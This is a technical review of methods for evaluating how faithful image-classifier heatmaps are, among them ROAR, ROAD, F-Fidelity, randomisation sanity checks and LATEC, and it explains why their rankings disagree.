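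Much smaller removals can also lower a model's accuracy. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) tested a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Setting a random 5% of the pixels to zero lowered the network's accuracy from 73.23% to 56.70%, and 10% lowered it to 41.81%. Removing 10% of the words from film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy much less, from 82.45% to 79.82%. Results about removal scores for language models, such as those of Edin and colleagues, may therefore not carry over to images.

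### Removing and retraining

In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a method by Hooker and colleagues, the evaluator computes a heatmap for every training and test picture, replaces the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, trains networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measures their accuracy. If the heatmaps are good, accuracy should fall a lot. The study covered 18 explanation methods on three datasets. Including a variant that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest, it used 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

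Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random order of pixels or an edge-detection filter. VarGrad did far better, and so did a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them.

ROAR tests newly trained networks, not the one that the heatmaps explain, so this poor result for Integrated Gradients may not mean that its heatmaps are unfaithful. Suppose the original classifier recognises cows by their heads, and the heatmaps faithfully mark the heads. A new network trained on pictures with the heads removed can learn to recognise the legs instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the faithful heatmaps get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, the change of model and the redundancy in pictures. They argue that a large fall is still good evidence, because pixels whose removal hurts the new networks were probably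 informative to the original one too.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration with artificial data shows that the two questions can have very different answers. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result for this order.

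Another reading of the result is that the original model really does depend on the 12 uninformative features. The experiment's formula adds the same random disturbance, in varying amounts, to all 16 features. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four, and a least-squares fit, the method used in the experiment, will generally do so. The model's output should then change when the 12 features are removed. On this reading, the test without retraining was right about the model, which is what faithfulness concerns, and ROAR was right about which features hold information on the label.

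### The shape of the removed area

Retraining also creates a new source of error. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on masks, black-and-white pictures showing which pixels had been removed. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the network reached almost 80% accuracy for one kind of heatmap, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. If a heatmap traces a horse exactly, removing the pixels it marks leaves a horse-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives a good heatmap a bad score.

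Shape can also work in the other direction. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of 200 bird species. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle. Neither uses any information about the model. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
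|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Under ROAR, the random rectangle scores far better as an explanation than the random pixels. A network can use neighbouring pixels to infer an isolated missing pixel, but not a missing head. This may account for part of the original ranking, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels all over the picture.

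Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. Blurring uses neither the model nor the picture, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal levels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own heatmaps brought their ROAR result level with that of two methods with smoother heatmaps.

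Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a heatmap is more informative. They are right, but blurring could still make a heatmap more accurate. The average of ten noisy thermometer readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. The rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias, because improved accuracy can't explain its score.

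### Less visible replacements

Remove and Debias (ROAD), a method by Rong and colleagues, makes removed pixels harder for a network to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. Where the neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averages. Rong and colleagues tested this by training a small network to find the replaced pixels. The network found nearly all of them when they had a fixed colour and made many more mistakes when they were averages.

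The less visible replacement made the rankings more consistent. With a fixed colour, ranking eight explanation methods by removing the most relevant pixels first gave an order unrelated to the one from removing the least relevant first (rank correlation −0.01). With averages, the correlation was 0.61, and retraining made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. ROAD therefore tests the original network, and it took 33 seconds per explanation method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

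However, averaging the neighbours restores some of the information the evaluator removed. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the average is a good estimate of a single missing pixel, but it cannot recover the detail in the middle of a large hole. Removing scattered pixels therefore destroys less evidence than removing the same number in one place. Like ROAR, ROAD should then give smooth heatmaps better scores, and blurring the heatmaps did improve the ROAD result in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues.

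### Fine-tuning on randomly masked pictures

Zheng and colleagues leave the holes visible and train a copy of the classifier further on pictures with up to 10% of the pixels masked at random. Because the masks don't depend on any heatmap, their shapes cannot reveal the class, and one copy is enough for testing all explanation methods. On CIFAR-100, the copy classified 73.10% of intact pictures correctly and 72.97% of pictures with 10% of the pixels missing. The original classifier's accuracy dropped to 41.81% when 10% of the pixels were missing.

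The test never removes more pixels than were removed from the copy's training pictures. The evaluator selects the top-ranked pixels, removes a random half of them, up to a cap of 10% of the picture, and checks whether the copy still gives the right answer. The evaluator makes 50 random draws per picture, and the score is the fall in the share of correct answers. A CIFAR-100 picture has 1,024 pixels. If the evaluator selects the top 10%, each draw removes 51 pixels. If it selects the top 50%, a random half would be 256 pixels, so the cap applies and each draw removes 102.

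The copy is closer to the model that the heatmaps explain than ROAR's new networks are, but it is still a different model. A network that has learned to cope with missing pixels may rely on more parts of the picture than it did before. Zheng and colleagues found that the more pixels they masked in fine-tuning, the less the copy's predictions agreed with the original's. In one case, fine-tuning also lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on intact pictures from 50.25% to 46.91%. The researchers also show that Grad-CAM heatmaps of the original and the copy look alike, but this is weak evidence that the two models use the same parts of the picture, because the experiment is meant to test whether heatmaps show what a network uses.

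### Ranking deliberately degraded heatmaps

To validate the score, Zheng and colleagues made heatmaps whose correct order they knew. They took the output of an established explanation method and mixed in random noise at six levels from 0 to 100%. The correct order runs from least noise to most. The table shows how well four scores recovered this order when the most relevant pixels are removed. A value of 1 means exactly the right order and −1 exactly the reverse; the published correlations have the opposite sign. R-Fidelity, the predecessor of F-Fidelity, removes a random part of the selected pixels but skips the fine-tuning. LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

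| Pictures and heatmap | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity has the best or joint best result in every row, but its 0.26 for LayerCAM is poor for a task as easy as telling a heatmap from noise. All four scores gave the correct order when the least relevant pixels were removed first, so the difficulty arises when the most relevant ones are removed first.

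ROAR's most surprising results are for Grad-CAM, where it ranked the noisier heatmaps above the cleaner ones, although Song and colleagues had found that ROAR favours smooth heatmaps. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the shape of the removed regions leaked information, or that the retraining did not converge properly. Grad-CAM was also the exception in Song's experiments, as blurring had no clear effect on its results. ROAR therefore doesn't seem to have a constant bias that a reader could allow for.

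The validation doesn't separate faithfulness from smoothness, because adding noise to a heatmap reduces both. A formula that measured only smoothness, without running the model, would probably rank the six versions of a Grad-CAM heatmap correctly. Passing this test shows that a score can detect noise, but not that users can rely on it to choose between two clean heatmaps that highlight different things, which is what they normally need to do.

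### A winning score of 0.11

Zheng and colleagues also used F-Fidelity to compare Grad-CAM with plain gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures. Grad-CAM did better, scoring 0.1123 against 0.0672. These scores mean that removing the pixels Grad-CAM highlighted lowered the network's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the pixels the gradients highlighted.

Grad-CAM ranks first, but its score is near the bottom of a scale that seems to end at 1. Neither the low score nor the top rank shows whether Grad-CAM succeeded, because the design of the test keeps scores low. The test removes at most 10% of the picture, and the network has been trained to cope with such removals. The score is also an average over selections of different sizes. When the selection covers 95% of the picture, the removed pixels can come from almost anywhere, so the heatmap hardly affects the result.

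Individual pictures could score much higher. In one published example, Grad-CAM scored 0.6190 and gradients scored 0.1019. The comparison doesn't include a random heatmap, so it's unclear how much of the 0.0672 for gradients is due to chance. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the same pictures, so they advise using these scores only to compare methods within that set.

### Scrambling the model's weights

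An evaluator can also alter the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input. After each step, they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

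As Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when no trained weights were left. These stable heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided Backprop still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, although the labels the network had memorised were unrelated to the digits.

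Integrated Gradients heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had lost their learned weights. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when the comparison used absolute values, but fell to zero almost at once when it included signs. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so part of the image appears in the heatmap whatever the gradients are.

Adebayo and colleagues use the test only to reject methods. A heatmap that doesn't depend on what the network learned can't show what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a method can pass perfectly without explaining anything. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would do so, since its heatmap would change completely whenever the weights changed.

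Even failing the randomisation test may not show that a heatmap method is unfaithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed on these pictures. One possible reason is that a picture with a single object on an empty background gives any network, trained or not, little else to respond to, so a heatmap that stays on the object may be correct both before and after randomisation. Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition for faithfulness, and an evaluator needs pictures on which a faithful heatmap would have to change.

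The test is also of little use for judging which method is better. On the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, Guided Backprop, which fails the test, had a higher mass accuracy than plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which pass. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) measured two things for nine explanation methods: the correlation between heatmaps before and after randomisation, and a fidelity score (the insertion score minus the deletion score). The correlations for RISE, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients were −0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, so all three pass easily, but their fidelity scores were 0.42, 0.37 and 0.29.

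### Masks of very different size

Separately from the problem of off-distribution inputs, insertion and deletion scores can fail to penalize a heatmap for marking areas the model doesn't need. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, compared two heatmaps for the same picture of a handwritten digit. One marked 24.7% of the picture as relevant and the other marked 88.7%, including large areas that the model clearly did not need, but the two heatmaps had nearly the same insertion and deletion scores.

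These scores use only the order of the pixels, so if both heatmaps rank the digit first, the output recovers equally fast during insertion, whether the remaining pixels have a relevance of 0.01 or 0.9. In a sense, the scores are right, since both heatmaps rank the most important pixels first. But a user looking at the heatmap with values of 0.9 sees a picture that is almost entirely red and concludes that the model used almost all of the image.

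Singh and colleagues propose a score with a penalty for size. It compares how well the model does with the highlighted pixels to how well it does without them, then subtracts the share of the picture that the heatmap marks as relevant. The penalty lowered the small mask's score from 0.864 to 0.617 and the large mask's from 0.868 to −0.019.

The penalty solves this case but lowers the highest possible score for models that use much of the picture. The first part of the score cannot exceed 1, so if a landscape classifier uses 60% of the image, even a perfect heatmap can score no more than 0.4, while a perfect heatmap for a model that uses 5% can score 0.95. A smaller mask is better only when both masks explain the same model equally well. The score also depends on the threshold that separates relevant pixels from the rest, and Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the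 highest score.

Zheng and colleagues estimate the right size for a selection without assuming that smaller is better. They used pictures in which a coloured digit filled between 10 and 25% of the area, and measured the F-Fidelity score as the selection grew. The score rose until the selection was as large as the digit. It eventually fell with larger selections, because more and more of the removed pixels came from the background. The turning point shows how much of the picture matters, if the heatmap ranks the pixels correctly.

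### Training heatmaps to maximise the score

If insertion and deletion scores measure faithfulness, it makes sense to produce heatmaps that maximise them, as Møller and colleagues did with a method called Ra-NEM. A second network takes the classifier's internal values as input and outputs a heatmap. In training, the software picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels with the highest relevance, replaces the others and runs the classifier on the result. It then adjusts the second network, but not the classifier, so that the classifier's original answer keeps a high probability.

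Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, measured on 1,000 ImageNet pictures outside its training set. The next best method, which works on only three of the classifiers, scored 0.455. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on the oldest, VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. Once trained, Ra-NEM draws a heatmap in about 4 milliseconds, while RISE takes about 13 seconds.

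Møller and colleagues argue that optimising the score directly is more principled than relying on a rule of thumb that happens to score well, because researchers widely accept the score as a measure of faithfulness. They also guard against some of its known faults by varying k and by using black, blur and noise as replacements in training. When they scored heatmaps for one classifier with each replacement, Ra-NEM came first every time.

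That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Ra-NEM had trained with all three replacements. Ra-NEM's lead also depended on the replacement used in the evaluation. It beat RISE by 0.466 to 0.267 with black pixels, but only by 0.261 to 0.198 with blur.

A larger difficulty is that a high score is weaker evidence for a method that was trained to achieve it. Integrated Gradients was not designed to do well in removal experiments, so if it does, a natural explanation is that it has found the pixels that the classifier uses. Ra-NEM's high score has a simpler explanation, because Ra-NEM was trained for it. Its training reinforces anything that keeps the probability of "cow" high in an altered picture. This includes marking the pixels that the classifier uses in the intact picture, but it could also include leaving fragments that the classifier mistakes for a cow because it has never seen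 such fragments. Either could produce a high score, and the more thoroughly a method optimises the score, the more likely it is to find the second kind of solution if one exists. The same doubt applies to the explanation method that Singh and colleagues trained on an approximation of their own score.

Ra-NEM's heatmaps may still be faithful. They passed the randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.05, and on average changed less than those of any other method when the evaluators added slight noise to the pictures. But neither result is evidence that they mark the right pixels, and a heatmap that never changes would get a perfect score on the noise test. In another test, blackening an average of 16.8% of a picture using Ra-NEM's heatmaps was enough to change ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This test also removes pixels by blackening them, so it is close to what Ra-NEM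 was trained for. More convincing tests would replace pixels in a way that was not used in training, or use a network whose workings are known, such as the one that Zhang and colleagues built by hand.

An optimised heatmap can be useful even if its faithfulness is in doubt, because it shows how high the score can go with less computation than the search by Edin and colleagues. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 0.397, which is hard to interpret alone. Ra-NEM reached 0.607 on the same pictures, so Integrated Gradients achieved at most 65% of the highest possible score.

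## Tests of whether the scores are reliable and agree

A high fidelity score is informative only if the scoring method is sound, and researchers have tested this too. They borrowed the main ideas from psychological testing, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures the intended property. A bathroom scale that always shows 5 kg too much is reliable but not valid. One that shows 60 kg now and 75 kg a minute later cannot be valid, because at least one of the readings is wrong. A fidelity score must therefore be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone doesn't show that it measures fidelity.

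Tomsett and colleagues started by testing the scores' reliability, which requires only the scores. Testing their validity would also require the true relevance of each pixel, which evaluators rarely know for a trained network.

### Ranking methods picture by picture

The experiment compared four explanation methods on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy: plain gradients, Gradient×Input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive relevance. It also included an edge detector, which ignores the model, as a fifth method. All five were scored on 10,000 test pictures, using the faithfulness estimate and AOPC with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed. Everything was run twice, once replacing removed pixels with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours.

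Each picture then acts like a judge who ranks the methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judges agree:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. For complete rankings without ties, it is practically equal to the average rank correlation between two pictures. Researchers often take a value below 0.65 as a sign of unreliable ratings. These are the results, with AOPC measured after 100 pixels:

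| Score | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because the edge detector ranks low on most pictures, which makes the task easy. Without the edge detector, it drops to 0.37. The average scores hide this inconsistency. They are very precise because they cover 10,000 pictures, but scores vary widely from picture to picture.

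A low alpha does not necessarily mean the score is flawed. Human judges in a psychological study all rate the same candidates, but here each picture has its own heatmaps. One method may be more faithful for frogs and another for ships, in which case even a perfectly valid score would rank the methods differently from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores depended on the class, with frogs getting better AOPC values than most classes when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. The effect of the replacement colour is clearer evidence against the score, because switching to random colours lowered alpha from 0.37 to 0.13 even though the model and the heatmaps stayed the same.

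### Correlations between scores

If several scores measure faithfulness, a heatmap that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Tomsett and colleagues calculated the correlations between scores across pictures for each heatmap method. The correlations between the two versions of AOPC that differ only in the replacement colour were between 0.57 and 0.77. The correlations between the faithfulness estimate and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients.

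AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first was positively correlated with AOPC with the least relevant pixels removed first, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.77. A high value is good in the first order and a low value is good in the second, so pictures with a good score in one order tended to have a bad score in the other. A likely reason is that some pictures are fragile, and removing any pixels from them lowers the output, which would raise AOPC in both orders whatever the heatmap. Rescaling each score to its attainable range, as Edin and colleagues propose, should remove some of this effect.

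Changing the order of removal also reversed the ranking of the methods. Gradient×Input or DeepSHAP ranked first, depending on the replacement colour, when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient×Input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. First, an edge detector assigns low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over these with the average colour removes little information, so the detector gets an excellent score without using the model. Second, the pixels that Gradient×Input and DeepSHAP ranked "least relevant" were the most negative ones, which supposedly count against the class. Removing them should raise the output, but the classifier was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the pictures, so the output had little room to rise.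 On the 1,600 pictures where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order.

Tomsett and colleagues used one model and one task, and they present their study as an illustration that scores can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended the analysis to more scores and eight datasets. They also found that the scores seemed to measure different things, and that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another.

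Consistency from one input to the next seems easier to achieve than agreement. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested eight scores for heatmaps that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its answer. Most of the scores ranked the methods consistently across inputs, but agreement between methods was low.

### A model whose explanation is known

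*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* tests validity directly by using a decision tree, a model simple enough to read. The tree checks the brightness of one pixel, and the result determines which pixel it checks next, until it reaches a prediction. The study assigns each pixel the tree used a relevance based on how well that check separated the training images, and treats these relevances as a perfect explanation.

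The trees learned to predict a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses a picture contains. One dataset has a black background and the other has textured backgrounds. The table shows the average scores on 2,000 pictures from each dataset. Faithfulness correlation works by altering groups of pixels, as MuFidelity does. Region perturbation is a form of AOPC.

| Score | Perfect value, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
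|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

None of the four scores reached its perfect value, so the study concludes that they are not reliable enough for real use and calls for better ones.

This conclusion is too strong, because a correct explanation doesn't need to have these values. The highest possible AOPC depends on the model. For example, the two exactly correct explanations scored 0.75 and 0.90. The trees learned to predict numbers between about −0.92 and 0.92, and the formula doesn't make 1 the best possible result. Infidelity is 0 only if relevance is in units of the model's output, and a measure of how well a question separated the training images isn't in those units.

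Marking a pixel that the tree used can lower a heatmap's correlation score. Suppose the tree checks whether a certain pixel is dark, and the pixel is black. If the evaluator removes pixels by painting them black, removing this one changes nothing. The pixel then has high relevance but no measured effect, which lowers the correlation. The experiment establishes which pixels the tree used, but not how much relevance each should have.

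The results show that a reader cannot treat 0.79 as "79% faithful". The study scored only correct explanations, so we can't tell from it whether the scores would rank a correct explanation above a worse one. The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 is more worrying. The study attributes it to off-distribution inputs, which are more common when black patches appear on a textured background. However, each dataset had its own tree, so the background was not the only difference.

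### Eleven scores on the same heatmaps

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 scores, 11 of which are meant to measure faithfulness. The image part uses three networks on each of three datasets: everyday photographs, satellite pictures and retinal scans. Klein and colleagues ranked the methods separately by each score. The table shows how the ranks of six methods varied across the 11 faithfulness scores, where 1 is the best rank and 17 the worst.

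| Method | Average rank | Standard deviation | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1 | 12 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1 | 11 |
| Guided Backprop | 7.6 | 5.3 | 1 | 17 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3 | 12 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1 | 16 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 2.9 | 9 | 17 |

Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 have a standard deviation of 4.9, so the ranks that the scores give Guided Backprop vary at least as much as random ranks would. The scores agree much more closely on LIME, which does badly, and on Expected Gradients, which does well. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines.

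Klein and colleagues also tested, for every combination of network and dataset, whether each method's ranks varied less across the scores than random ranks would. At their threshold, about 10% of the tests would pass by chance. On average 44% passed, ranging from none for occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, to all for Expected Gradients. Agreement among the scores is well above chance on average but depends heavily on the method.

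Some of the disagreement fits the earlier evidence that ROAD, the score that replaces pixels with averages of their neighbours, favours smooth heatmaps. The top six methods under ROAD are the three relatives of Grad-CAM and the three methods based on a transformer's attention, all of which produce coarse, smooth heatmaps. Guided Backprop, whose heatmaps consist of fine lines, comes last under ROAD but first on both faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate.

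### A case of strong agreement

Agreement can be much better. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) used 17 scores to compare 13 explanation methods across eight datasets and four models that read documents such as receipts and forms from their text, layout and page image. Five faithfulness scores correlated strongly in how they ranked the methods: the faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency, AOPC and the area between the curves for the two orders of removal. Sensitivity-n, another faithfulness score, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the others.

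Saifullah and colleagues found that monotonicity and infidelity correlated with none of the other scores because, in this setting, they varied too little to distinguish the methods. Monotonicity gives a heatmap 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed or restored, and 0 otherwise. The slightest noise breaks the pattern, so nearly every heatmap got 0. Infidelity was almost the same for most of the methods. The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence that these two scores measure a different aspect of faithfulness.

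The experimental setup probably helped the other scores agree. Saifullah and colleagues added up relevance over whole words and patches of the page, so each removal took away something substantial. They also tested candidate replacement values by replacing between 10% and 80% of the input at random and measuring how much the model's performance dropped. They kept the values that caused the smallest drop, reasoning that a larger drop was more likely to come from the strangeness of the input.

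Strong agreement between the scores doesn't establish that they are valid, even though it makes them look reliable. All five scores remove parts of the input and use the same replacement values, so a misleading replacement could distort them all in the same way. Some also share part of their calculation, since the area between the two curves includes the curve behind AOPC. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output, performed best overall. The scores do almost the same thing, which gives occlusion an advantage over methods that work differently.

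### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

Klein and colleagues found that the rankings of explanation methods were usually similar across networks and datasets, with LRP and methods related to Grad-CAM as the main exceptions. The rankings differed between types of data. LIME's average rank was 14.7 out of 17 for images but 5.2 out of 14 for point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space.

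Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) reported a more pessimistic result in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. They used 1,000 photographs to test 13 explanation methods on eight networks, one a conventional convolutional network and the other seven vision transformers of various designs. When they ranked the methods by the pointing game, the average correlation between the rankings for two networks was 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation was only 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the most different transformers.

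The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nishankar and colleagues used a localisation score and included more unusual networks. The method that moved most was Grad-CAM, which Klein and colleagues also list as an exception. The pointing game itself may have lowered the correlation, because eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92 on the convolutional network and small differences decided their order.

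These high scores were also misleading. The target was a box around the object, and a random point would land in it 61% of the time. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on three of the transformers. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured mass accuracy, the share of relevance inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the same networks, compared with 0.18 for a random heatmap.

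Faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods. The averages for every method and network lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no consistent ranking across the networks (p = 0.57). The settings explain much of this. The evaluators calculated the correlation for each picture from only 20 alterations. Correlations calculated from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is almost exactly the spread they observed between pictures. Each alteration changed only 224 of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent. The evaluators had also converted all relevances to absolute values, so the heatmaps no longer showed whether a pixel should raise or lower the output.

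Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings. They mostly used the defaults of the Quantus toolkit, but cut the number of alterations from 100 to 20 to save time. More or larger alterations might give a usable score. Gevaert and colleagues found that their variant of Sensitivity-n had less noise on large images.

### Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM change places

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark and the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues rank Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM in opposite orders. On CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backprop placed 58% of its relevance on the object in question and Grad-CAM only 9%, but Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests and Guided Backprop fails them.

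Both results can be right, because Grad-CAM's heatmaps can depend on everything the network has learned and still be too coarse to mark the small objects in CLEVR-XAI.

Guided Backprop must be using something that the network has learned about the question when it does well on CLEVR-XAI. It placed 58% of its relevance on the object each question concerns, which covers about 16% of the total area of the objects on average. Supporters of the randomisation test could argue that it does well because it traces edges, and the only strong edges on a plain grey surface belong to objects. But each scene contains several objects, so we would expect a method that only traces edges to place roughly 16% of its relevance on the relevant one.

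Guided Backprop passed a later version of the randomisation test that used pictures with two objects each, so its earlier failure may reflect the pictures more than the method.

LRP's results also conflict. It came first on CLEVR-XAI but had an average rank of 12.5 out of 17 in LATEC. Arras and colleagues had chosen LRP's rules using CLEVR-XAI itself. Klein and colleagues point out that LRP assigns relevance to so few pixels that it misses some that matter, and that its usual rules do not work on transformers. Each ranking applies to the version of LRP and the networks used in that study.

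### Two correct measurements with opposite results

Many researchers treat disagreement between scores as measurement error that better scores would remove. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* takes this view and offers its decision trees as a benchmark for finding those scores. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement would remain even if every measurement were exact.

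Suppose a classifier has learned two signs of a cow: a head, and legs standing in grass. It gives these probabilities for "cow":

| What the picture shows | Probability |
|---|---|
| Head, legs and grass | 0.90 |
| Head only | 0.50 |
| Legs only | 0.30 |
| Legs and grass (head removed) | 0.70 |
| Head and grass (legs removed) | 0.55 |

One heatmap marks the head and another marks the legs. A faithful heatmap should have low sufficiency (the fall in probability when only the marked part remains) and high comprehensiveness (the fall in probability when the marked part is removed).

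| Heatmap | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Legs | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |

The head does better on sufficiency, and the legs do better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the head is better evidence on its own, but removing the legs weakens the prediction more. Without the legs, the grass is of little use as evidence. Training the classifier on pictures with missing parts would make the altered pictures more familiar to it, but might not change this pattern.

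Shanklin and colleagues prove the same point for three scores at once. They construct a model with four inputs and an output of 20, and three explanations of that output. Each explanation is the best of the three on one score:

| Explanation | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
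| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

In this model, adding an input never lowers the output, so the conflict doesn't depend on inputs that count against the answer.

Their explanation is that "faithful" means accurate, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A heatmap that marks the head could mean that the output depends on the head, that the head is enough for the output, or that removing the head would lower the output by a certain amount. The general definition of faithfulness does not settle which of these the heatmap means, which altered pictures to compare with the original, or how to combine the comparisons. For example, infidelity averages its comparisons and faithfulness correlation correlates them, so only infidelity changes when the whole heatmap is scaled up.

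Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight scores in a common form to show where they differ. AOPC and comprehensiveness, for instance, differ only in which altered pictures they compare with the original.

On this view, the choice of score should depend on the purpose of the explanation. A radiologist needs comprehensiveness to find out whether a classifier would change its answer if the lesion were absent, and sufficiency to find out whether the lesion alone would produce the answer.

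The purpose does not always settle the matter. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. The equal split is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, and neither appears in the notice. The law requires accurate reasons but does not specify how to treat such combinations.

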